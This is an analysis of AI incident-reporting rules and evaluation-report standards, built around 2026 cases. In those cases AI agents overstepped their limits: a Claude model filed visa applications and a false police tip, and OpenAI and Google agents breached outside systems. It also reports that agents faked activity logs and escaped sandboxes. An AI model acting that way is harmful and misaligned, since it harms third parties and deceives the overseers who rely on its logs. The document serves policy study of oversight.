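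The limits that an agent breaks can be implicit, which matters because few operators write down everything an agent shouldn't do. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two episodes in which a small Claude model submitted forms on real websites. In one, the model broke an explicit limit, because the tester had told it to stop before the final submission. In the other, it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Most people would probably agree that a tester doesn't want invented evidence sent to homicide detectives, but this is a judgement about an unwritten rule, and two developers could easily judge it differently.

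The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines by the risk of a control incident, meaning that an agent almost broke a limit. This threshold is much lower than in any of the laws. The EU's abandoned draft would have defined a near miss as an event that almost caused serious harm.

The guidance then describes three sets of reports. The developer should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. It should make any legally required reports, then voluntarily report the control incident or near miss to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Where appropriate, it should also tell the public "as early as feasible," according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

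The agencies want developers to focus their voluntary reports on what the agent did without permission and why. In a conventional security report, a company might say only that somebody gained access to a server and that it has fixed the flaw. Another developer couldn't tell from that whether its own agents might do the same thing.

### The visa applications under each scheme

HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* describes the twenty visa applications as incomplete. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes an official who said that Anthropic contacted the department on Thursday 8 October and that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

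The task force said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The only exact discovery date available is 28 September, for the police tip, so the deadlines below assume that the company found the visa applications the same day.

| Scheme | Did it require a report? | Deadline, had it applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD framework | No: voluntary, and none of the listed harms occurred | None |
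| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No: no high-risk system and no serious harm | 13 October |
| EU code, Commitment 9 | No: no serious harm or serious breach | 13 October, or 3 October for a cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | No: no death, injury or qualifying deception | 13 October |
| New York, RAISE Act | No: same reasons, and not yet in force | 1 October |
| ETSI expression | No: creates no duty | None |
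| NIST, NSA and CISA | No, but it covers the event | No fixed limit |

None of the seven schemes required a report. The visa provision in Annex III of the EU's AI Act refers to systems that help authorities examine applications, whereas this model was used on the applicant's side. Anthropic had signed the EU's code, but the code did not require a report because the applications caused none of the harms it lists.

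The October guidance covers the case, though the agencies published it a week too late for Anthropic to use. Nobody told the model to apply for real visas, and unauthorized contact with outsiders is one of the agencies' examples. The only real doubt is whether the action was significant. Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, while the task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Twenty false submissions to a federal agency seem significant enough, despite their low impact.

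The deadlines matter less than they might seem to, because those that run from discovery don't limit how long a developer takes to find an incident. Anthropic would have met California's deadline by five days and missed New York's by a week. It would have missed a 72-hour limit on any discovery date in late September, but met the 15-day limit if it found the applications on 23 September or later. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) excerpts Anthropic's report, in which the company wrote that it found most of these cases in a review of test transcripts that began in July. A developer that never reviewed its transcripts would not have missed any deadline that runs from discovery.

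Press accounts disagree even about the year of the applications. PJ Media dates the nineteen August applications to 2025, and HuffPost dates them to 2026. The official quoted by Curi and colleagues gave only the months, which usually means the current year, so 2026 is more likely. If 2025 were correct, the department would have heard from Anthropic about fourteen months after the applications, rather than about two. California's form and Commitment 9 both ask for the date, so a report following either one would have settled the question for anyone who could read it.

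Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the cases into four kinds of behaviour, one of which was submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave fewer details about each case for the same reason.

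Readers therefore have to combine two sources. The State Department supplied the number of applications and the months. Search Engine Journal, summarizing Anthropic's account, says an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy of the form failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. This is probably the visa case, though Anthropic didn't identify the agency. According to the same account, the company responded by cutting off live internet access in all internal evaluations.

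Together, these sources provide most of the information listed in Commitment 9: approximate dates, the affected party, a short chain of events, a rough description of the model and what the company did next. They don't include how often the model attempted the task without submitting anything real. None of California's fields or the nine in Commitment 9 covers that, so even a complete report wouldn't have been enough to calculate a failure rate.

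### The White House's eighth scheme

The White House task force responded to the disclosure on 9 October with a demand that could be counted as an eighth scheme. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa case prompted what the task force called its first "action". In its full statement, the task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately", repair the damage and work with the affected organisations to prevent a repeat. It expected Anthropic to be fully open with the organisations involved and the public.

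The visa applications clearly fall under this demand, since they prompted it, but its scope is otherwise hard to judge. The statement doesn't define an incident, so a developer can't tell whether the demand covers every unwanted action by a model or only those that affect somebody else. It also doesn't specify when "immediately" begins, so a developer could start counting when a monitoring program flags a transcript, when an employee reads it, or when the company has confirmed what happened.

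The statement also complained of "delayed notification" without naming a deadline that Anthropic had missed. A company facing this demand might reasonably report everything it can, or report only events that outsiders are likely to find anyway. Under New York's law, which has a narrow definition and a definite deadline, both sides could at least tell whether the company had complied.

### Fields for agents

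Most of these forms could describe a system that gives one bad answer, such as a faulty diagnosis. They are less suited to an agent that takes two hundred steps, stores notes for later and passes some of the work to other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a security report about an agent should contain. Their suggestions include:

- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory
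- which tools it used, and what it had permission to use
- how much autonomy it had, both in theory and at the time
- how it communicated with other agents and delegated work to them

They would describe an incident as a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that led to it. Commitment 9's "chain of events" has room for this, but leaves the level of detail to the developer. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. But it doesn't require the logs to record tool calls or changes to memory, so two companies could comply with the Act and still keep logs that can't be compared.

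In the visa case, a trajectory would show whether the model mistook the live site for the practice copy or submitted the form after identifying the site as live. The published accounts don't settle this. The difference matters to other developers because the first failure calls for a better test environment, while the second is a worse problem.

More detailed reports also carry more risk. The experts worried that reports might leak personal data or company secrets, and that attackers might target the reporting system. A central collection of detailed agent failures would be useful to someone who wanted to cause more of them. These risks seem a good reason to pair a short public report with a longer confidential one. None of the state laws provides for this.

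### Schemes still under construction

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a more permanent version of its advice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to handling computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. NIST also plans to examine what AI incident reports need that existing guidance doesn't provide.

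Dividing the guide this way would suit the invoice example, because the hidden instruction and the agent's bad decision would belong in different parts. It would also give companies that deploy AI systems, as well as the developers that train them, a place to find advice on both problems. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the workshop behind the plan wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents.

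The White House task force working on national standards for incident reports will have to decide whether to set the reporting threshold at broken limits, as the agencies do, at death or catastrophe, as the states do, or somewhere in between. If it recommends a mandatory rule at least as strict as California's, California could accept federal reports in place of its own. A voluntary standard would more likely add another form to the existing ones.

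The Secure AI Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in 2024, proposed a voluntary public database of AI security and safety incidents. It didn't pass, and by late November 2026 neither had that year's bipartisan disclosure bills. Australia announced a plan in November 2026 but has no scheme for developers to follow yet.

### What has converged, and who moved first

The formats have converged most on the basic fields. A developer that recorded the date, the model, what happened, who was affected and how it responded could begin almost any of these reports. The OECD and the AI Act both list harms to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, though the Act qualifies most of these harms with "serious". New York and California use the same threshold. The longest reporting deadline is fifteen days in both European schemes and in California.

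The formats still differ widely in who receives the reports. A report of a single event could go to the AI Office in Brussels, California's emergency services, New York's financial regulator, two federal security bodies and the organisation whose website the model used. Near misses are still mostly excluded, and the reporting periods set by the laws start at slightly different moments.

Public bodies moved first, mostly before the scandals of 2026. The Commission proposed a reporting duty in 2021, the OECD published its definition of an incident in 2024, and both states' legislatures acted in 2025. The October guidance appeared a week after the visa case was disclosed and may have been partly a reaction to it. But it was also a step towards a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI action plan, and members of a NIST working group had already commented on the text. Only the task force's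 demand was clearly a direct response to a public failure.

Under the economic explanation, insurers, customers and investors should have taken the lead, but none of them wrote any of the seven schemes. Its prediction that a common format would emerge first fits the schemes better. But it also predicted thresholds based on financial loss, and the laws mostly use death, injury and damage to public services. California's threshold does include a monetary amount, but it is $1 billion, far above the losses that most insurance policies cover.

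The OECD's framework fits the technical explanation, since it took shape without a scandal and exists to make records comparable. The explanation also predicted a low reporting threshold that includes near misses, and the October guidance has one. Legislators' decisions to remove near misses count against the explanation, though perhaps only as an account of what lawmakers want. The legal forms also omit the number of times the model performed the task, which a researcher would have asked for.

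If the autonomy explanation is right, outsiders should concentrate on thresholds and deadlines, and the American state laws largely do. California defines a critical safety incident in detail but requires only a four-item report. It is harder to explain why suspicious legislators would choose thresholds that let nearly everything in 2026 go unreported. Pressure from developers or worry about burdening them could explain it, but the texts of the laws can't show which mattered more.

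Some of the convergence doesn't require any of the three explanations, because drafters who need a number or a definition often take one from an existing law. The AI Act's deadlines match those for medical devices, New York copied California, and the American agencies based their guidance on an existing guide to computer security. A fifteen-day limit shared by two laws may therefore be weak evidence that anyone wanted AI incident reports to be comparable.

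## Evaluation-report formats compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed formats for evaluation reports, is a proposed voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Researchers wrote it, whereas public bodies wrote most of the formats for incident reports. Most of the eight authors worked at METR, GovAI or SecureBio, which designs biology tests for AI models. They built on an earlier checklist by one of them and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

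### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): the danger the test concerns, the scores that would show the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer
- Test construction and grading (9): the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers
- Elicitation (3): the model version, the safeguards that were active, and what the testers did to get the model's best performance
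- Performance (3): the score, its uncertainty, and results under other test conditions
- Baseline (5): how human experts did on the same test, or another comparison if there are no human scores
- Interpretation (5): the developer's conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time available to consider the results before release, and any disagreements

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only a defined minimum, and no points otherwise. For example, a score with a 95% confidence interval earns half a point for uncertainty. To earn the full point, the report must also give how many times the developer ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion.

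Only information in the report itself counts. If a test's designers published human scores in a paper and the developer's report leaves them out, the report gets no credit for them. This rule makes reports longer, but readers don't have to assemble the evidence from several documents.

A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. It can also black out parts of an example question. McCaslin and colleagues didn't want to force companies to reveal proprietary methods, so a company might try to use the exemption to protect trade secrets.

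STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a candid account of a bad test. STREAM warns against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. The companies had published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the grades measure how far ordinary practice was from the standard, not whether anyone was following it. These three companies were already among the most open. Some others had published no report on their best model, or had said too little to grade.

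For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, though only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three graders then discussed each judgement and invited the companies' safety teams to object before settling the grades. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but weren't neutral about them.

They counted 23 criteria, apparently because they treated alternatives such as human and automated grading as one. Across all the tests in all the reports, eight criteria were fully satisfied at least once, eight were only ever partly satisfied, and seven were never satisfied. No single test came close to these combined results. The Claude report at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-reported test, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory procedures but only 8 of 22 for a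 set of long-form questions about biological risk.

The companies left out different things, even when they used the same test. All three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which tests a model on laboratory problems. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for six tests, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the others. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

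In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. After the report came out, SecureBio recommended a version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed that recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might have reached its ceiling.

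None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers obtained the model's best performance, or explained what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, for instance, didn't show whether the questions tested memory or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may omit such details for fear of helping attackers, revealing commercial secrets or letting test questions leak into training data.

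### Later reports

These grades may no longer hold in late 2026, because Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed over time and had looked at only one subject and three documents.

More detail doesn't necessarily make results comparable. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a table of several companies' models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. According to the online essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, only the scores of two older Claude models in the table are comparable. The essay also reports that Anthropic had switched between averaging 5 and 10 attempts on a science test, and that OpenAI had reduced the number of answers in its majority vote on a mathematics test from 64 to 8.

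The change in voting is more serious than the change in averaging because it changes what the score measures. Averaging more attempts makes a score more precise but doesn't push it up or down. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote is then right about 71% of the time with 8 answers and about 95% with 64. Even if a report clearly states the number of votes, readers may still be unable to compare the score with last year's.

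### What NIST asks of statistical reporting

STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty but mostly lets the developer choose which one. NIST's *New Report* summarizes NIST AI 800-3, a technical publication from February 2026 on how to make that choice. The publication is not binding and mainly advises evaluators to state exactly what their score is meant to estimate and to disclose the assumptions behind the calculation.

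The publication distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which report writers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test samples. Readers who care about real use usually want generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the sample might be unusually easy or hard.

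For a model that tries each of *n* questions once and gets a share *p* right, an approximate 95% interval for generalized accuracy is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 60% on 50 questions therefore has an interval of about 14 points either way, from 46% to 74%. On 500 questions the interval is about 4 points either way, from 56% to 64%. If a rival model scored 70%, its lead could easily be luck on the shorter test but almost certainly wouldn't be on the longer one. (The evaluator could do somewhat better by comparing the two models question by question.)

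As with repeated agent runs, repeating a short test may add little. If a model always solves the same 30 of 50 questions, its benchmark accuracy is 60%, but its generalized accuracy stays uncertain by about 14 points however many times the test is run. If the model instead has a 60% chance of solving each question on each attempt, ten runs reduce the uncertainty to about 4 points. A report therefore needs to give both the number of questions and the number of attempts at each.

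Real tests lie between these extremes. NIST describes two sets of problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Across repeated attempts at the same question, the models were more consistent on questions about simple tables than on logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Extra attempts should therefore make the logic score more precise than they would the table score, which should benefit more from extra questions.

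The publication also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. On results from 22 models, this method often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions. It also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels corresponded little to which questions were hard for the models.

### Advice from government institutes

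The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, and it leaves tests of agents and of models' tendencies largely to other documents.

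Within those limits, it is very specific about records. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's answers and any AI grader's decisions, together with the model version, the company that hosted the model, the exact version of the test code, and all settings. They should record which prompts they tried and discarded, and whether safeguards were on. If a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, they should report that alongside the results. These records would also help developers who have signed the EU's code of practice, which requires evaluations to be reproducible.

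The network warns evaluators not to refine their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refining and 20–30% for the score, but it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. On a 50-question test, this split could leave only ten questions for the score, and a result of 60% would then have an interval of about 30 points either way.

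*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the view of the network's Canadian member. It advises both developers and outside evaluators on what to tell other people, whereas the network's guidance is mainly about running a test and keeping records. Under this advice, they should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, but it requires developers to disclose any part they played in creating the test.

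ISED recommends openness by default, with different amounts of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could see more sensitive material, and the developer would get a full account of any weaknesses. This resembles STREAM's exemption, except that ISED doesn't make the public report depend on a statement from an independent body. ISED also advises evaluators to keep a large part of each test private so that developers can't train models on it.

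ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The simple formula above gives 76% to 90%. ISED's figures match the Wilson formula, which is usually more reliable for small samples and high scores. A report should name its formula because the choice changes the interval, though only slightly here.

### Records that software can read

Thousands of model reports are hard for people to compare. Every Eval Ever, the shared format from Batzner and colleagues, stores each test run as a structured file that software can search. The file records the source of the result, the model, the test settings and the scores, and can include the individual answers. One field shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Another shows whether higher scores are better, since 0.31 might be good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding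 test.

The project provides programs that convert results from three widely used testing tools, so evaluators don't have to fill in the fields by hand. Once the project has accepted a record, contributors who want to change it must publish a correction or retract it.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, Every Eval Ever launched in February 2026, the same month Hugging Face began collecting test scores from its users. A contributor can send a record to both, and the score then appears on the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. By May the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. This growth doesn't show that developers have adopted the format, because volunteers can copy results from leaderboards and papers.

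*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used part of this collection to measure how complete public reporting is, examining about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. When a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the developer's record contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders had filled in 16.6% of them.

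These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is, since a setting may appear in a developer's original report and get lost when someone copies the score. But readers of the collection still can't use the lost settings. Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

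### A complete entry for an invented test

This example describes an invented test of an invented model, Heron 3. It combines the fields in STREAM with a few from the network and ISED.

| Field | Entry | What a reader couldn't conclude without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Tests whether Heron 3 could help a novice with a first degree in biology find mistakes in laboratory work. Does not test practical skill. | Which danger a high score points to |
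| Evaluator | The developer's safety team ran the test. An outside firm, paid by the developer, wrote the questions. | Who had an interest in the result |
| Decision rule | Sent to a government institute before the test: a score below 45% rules out expert-level help, and a higher score leads to further tests. | Whether the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score |
| Questions | 650 short-answer questions: 150 for refining prompts and 500 for the final score. | Whether the developer had tuned its prompts to the final questions |
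| Example | "A gel shows no DNA bands. Which step is missing?" Answer: adding the stain. Average difficulty. | Whether the questions resemble the stated danger |
| Answer key | Two biologists wrote it. Two others checked it and removed 14 ambiguous questions. | Whether mistakes in the key lowered the score |
| Grading | An AI grader (version and instructions in the appendix) agreed with experts on 94 of 100 sampled answers. | Whether the grader was too generous or too strict |
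| Model version | The released version, with safeguards on and off. | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Method | Web search, up to 20,000 tokens per answer, and the prompt in the appendix. Two people spent three weeks improving the prompt. | Whether more effort would probably have raised the score |
| Score | 60% with safeguards off (95% interval 56% to 64%) and 22% with them on (19% to 25%). Three attempts at each question. | Whether a difference between two scores might be luck |
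| Other conditions | 51% without web search, safeguards off (47% to 55%). | How much of the ability depended on the search tool |
| Human comparison | Twelve biologists each answered 100 of the questions in eight hours with web search. Average 52% (46% to 58%). | Whether 60% is a good score |
| Transcript review | Heron 3 remarked that it might be in a test in 2% of attempts. Reviewers found no cheating in 200 transcripts. | Whether the model behaved as it would in normal use |
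| Conclusion | The test can't rule out expert-level help. The developer will keep the safeguards on and study novices in a laboratory. | What the developer did about the result |
| Time and disagreement | The team had 16 days to consider the results before release. One of six reviewers wanted to wait for the laboratory study. | Whether the result could still have affected the release |
| Forecast | The next model, due in six months, will probably score above 70%. | How soon the developer may need stronger safeguards |
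| Withheld | Most of the questions, and the method for switching off the safeguards. The government institute has read both and confirms this description. | Whether the gaps protect the public or the company |

Leaving out one field could reverse the meaning of the report. If the developer published only the 22% score and omitted that the safeguards were on, readers would see a result far below the 45% threshold and conclude that Heron 3 couldn't give expert-level help, even though the developer's own test had failed to rule out such help.

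A developer could complete most of these entries in a sentence or two, because a team that had run the test properly would already know the answers. The main expense is the human comparison. At $200 an hour, the rate in one of STREAM's examples, the twelve biologists would cost $19,200 before any bonuses.

### Which parts have converged

| | STREAM | International network | ISED | Every Eval Ever |
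| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Fields provided, blanks allowed |
| Uncertainty | Required | Recommended | Recommended for almost all tests | Fields provided, blanks allowed |
| Individual answers | At least one example | Keep full logs | Share what is safe | Optional file |
| Evaluator's interests | Developer's role in creating the test | Assumes an outside evaluator | Conflicts of interest | Developer or outsider |
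| Results that would change the conclusion | Required | Outside its scope | Not in its minimum list | Not part of the format |

The four formats are most alike in how they treat test conditions and uncertainty, and much less alike on what a score should lead to. Only STREAM requires developers to explain what evidence would have changed their minds. None of the four sets a deadline for publication, although STREAM requires the developer to disclose how much time its staff had to consider the results.

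Under the technical explanation, definitions and test conditions should converge before layouts, and the written standards fit this well. Every Eval Ever even accepts different layouts and converts them. But researchers and measurement institutes wrote these standards, so their emphasis on what researchers need isn't surprising. Developers' published reports are a better test, and they fit the explanation less well. The spring 2025 reports lacked many of the details another laboratory would need to repeat the tests.

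The economic explanation predicted that a common layout would come first. The three reports didn't share one, and some of their gaps would have taken almost no effort to fill. Google, for example, could have copied expert scores from published papers. Perhaps customers weren't asking for such details, or the companies were in a hurry.

The autonomy explanation predicted that developers would keep thresholds vague and evidence inside the company. Security is a reasonable excuse for withholding test questions and methods of getting past safeguards, but a much weaker one for withholding a decision rule, since an attacker learns almost nothing from "above 45% we test further". Reed and colleagues suggest, more sympathetically, that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is young. That may well be right, but it also resembles the Victorian actuaries' case against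 fixed rules.

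## Whether developers report what may harm them

In 2026, hardly any law required developers to report what their agents did. Outsiders learned most of what they know because a developer, a victim or a journalist chose to publish it.

### The record of 2026

A dash means that the date is unclear.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Notice to government | Publication | Who published first |
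| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it itself | EU authorities, — | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | White House, by 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |
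| Anthropic model submits visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Late July | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | — | — | — | About four months later | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | — | — | — | September | Reuters |

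The Medicare dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges as a timeline. An OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending got into a government statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and it emailed the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia, on 10 September. Detection therefore took at most 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to tell the agency, which makes 83 in all. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* has one day more because that count starts on the American date and ends on the Australian one.)

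Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the Philadelphia police as saying that Anthropic took 72 days to discover what its model had done and nine more to tell them.

The two delays were nearly the same length, but OpenAI knew about its breach for at least a third of that time and Anthropic for only a ninth. OpenAI was slow to write to the victim, while Anthropic was mostly slow to look at its own test. The police called the whole two-month delay "unacceptable" without separating the time taken to discover the breach from the time taken to report it.

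The visa applications followed a similar pattern. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* cites a New York Times report that dates them between May and August 2026, which supports the later of the two years given in press accounts. The State Department heard about the May application 130 to 160 days after it was made, and about the August ones 38 to 68 days after. If Anthropic found the applications on the same day as the police tip, it took ten days to tell the department.

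Google's delay is harder to divide into time to detect the breach and time to disclose it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports roughly four months between Gemini's breach of three companies and Google's confirmation. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Both figures could be right if the shorter one starts when Google learned of the breach. Detection and disclosure would then have taken about two months each, but this is a guess.

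Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery of it to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's account. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so a regulator and the company could reasonably disagree about when the reporting period should have begun.

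### One victim set off most of the discoveries

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its earlier agent runs and found the Medicare case, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic also searched its records, covering 141,006 test runs, and found three breaches, the earliest from April. Anthropic published them on 30 July, at most ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A later, much larger search brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

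So the evidence had been in the developers' files for weeks or months before anybody read it. Anthropic had a partial excuse in the July cases. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, it believed the test environments had no internet access, so it had little reason to check whether its agents had attacked anyone.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only cases that were public by late November. An October incident with a five-month delay won't become public until March. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. A security company executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number at over 80. California's attorney general also cites 80 known incidents, according to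 CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Without a shared definition of an incident, we can't tell how much of the gap between 30 and 80 is due to concealment.

### Telling the victim and telling the public

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach wasn't among them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on its "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. The six reports came from faster tracks, so the public hears last about the cases that outsiders have most reason to care about.

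A good argument for this order is that an organisation with a weak system needs time to repair it before the weakness becomes public. The Australian documents suggest that victims may want even less publicity than developers do. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

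This argument doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings until it had finished its internal investigation, as Fischer and Presta report. It had also sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The government then took until 19 September to inform the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that investigators would look into why government systems had missed the breach.

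### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, so only the law's category for deception by a model could have applied, and it's not obvious whether it did. KQED and Mission Local both report that the law excludes evaluations, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time. But the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. The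 state could still have excluded the incident by concluding that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in California, New York or Illinois, which use essentially the same definition. A lack of reports in these states is therefore very little evidence about the companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Outsiders can't easily check, because incident reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions for trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

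In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law's stricter predecessor, also wants changes. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one, but not the police tip or the visa applications, because filling in a public form doesn't bypass security controls. The quoted passage would also require developers only to monitor for such conduct, not to report what they find.

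### Mandatory reports with penalties

The simplest remedy is to require a report and punish companies that don't send one. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force that is considering this, said on 17 October that a developer is responsible if its product hacks somebody. But at its first meeting the task force planned "early warnings and systemized notifications" from developers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

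A penalty for late reports can shorten only the time between discovery and the report. If Anthropic had called the Philadelphia police on the day it found the tip, the delay would still have been 72 days, down from 81. Same-day reporting by OpenAI would still have left a Medicare delay of 54 days, down from 83.

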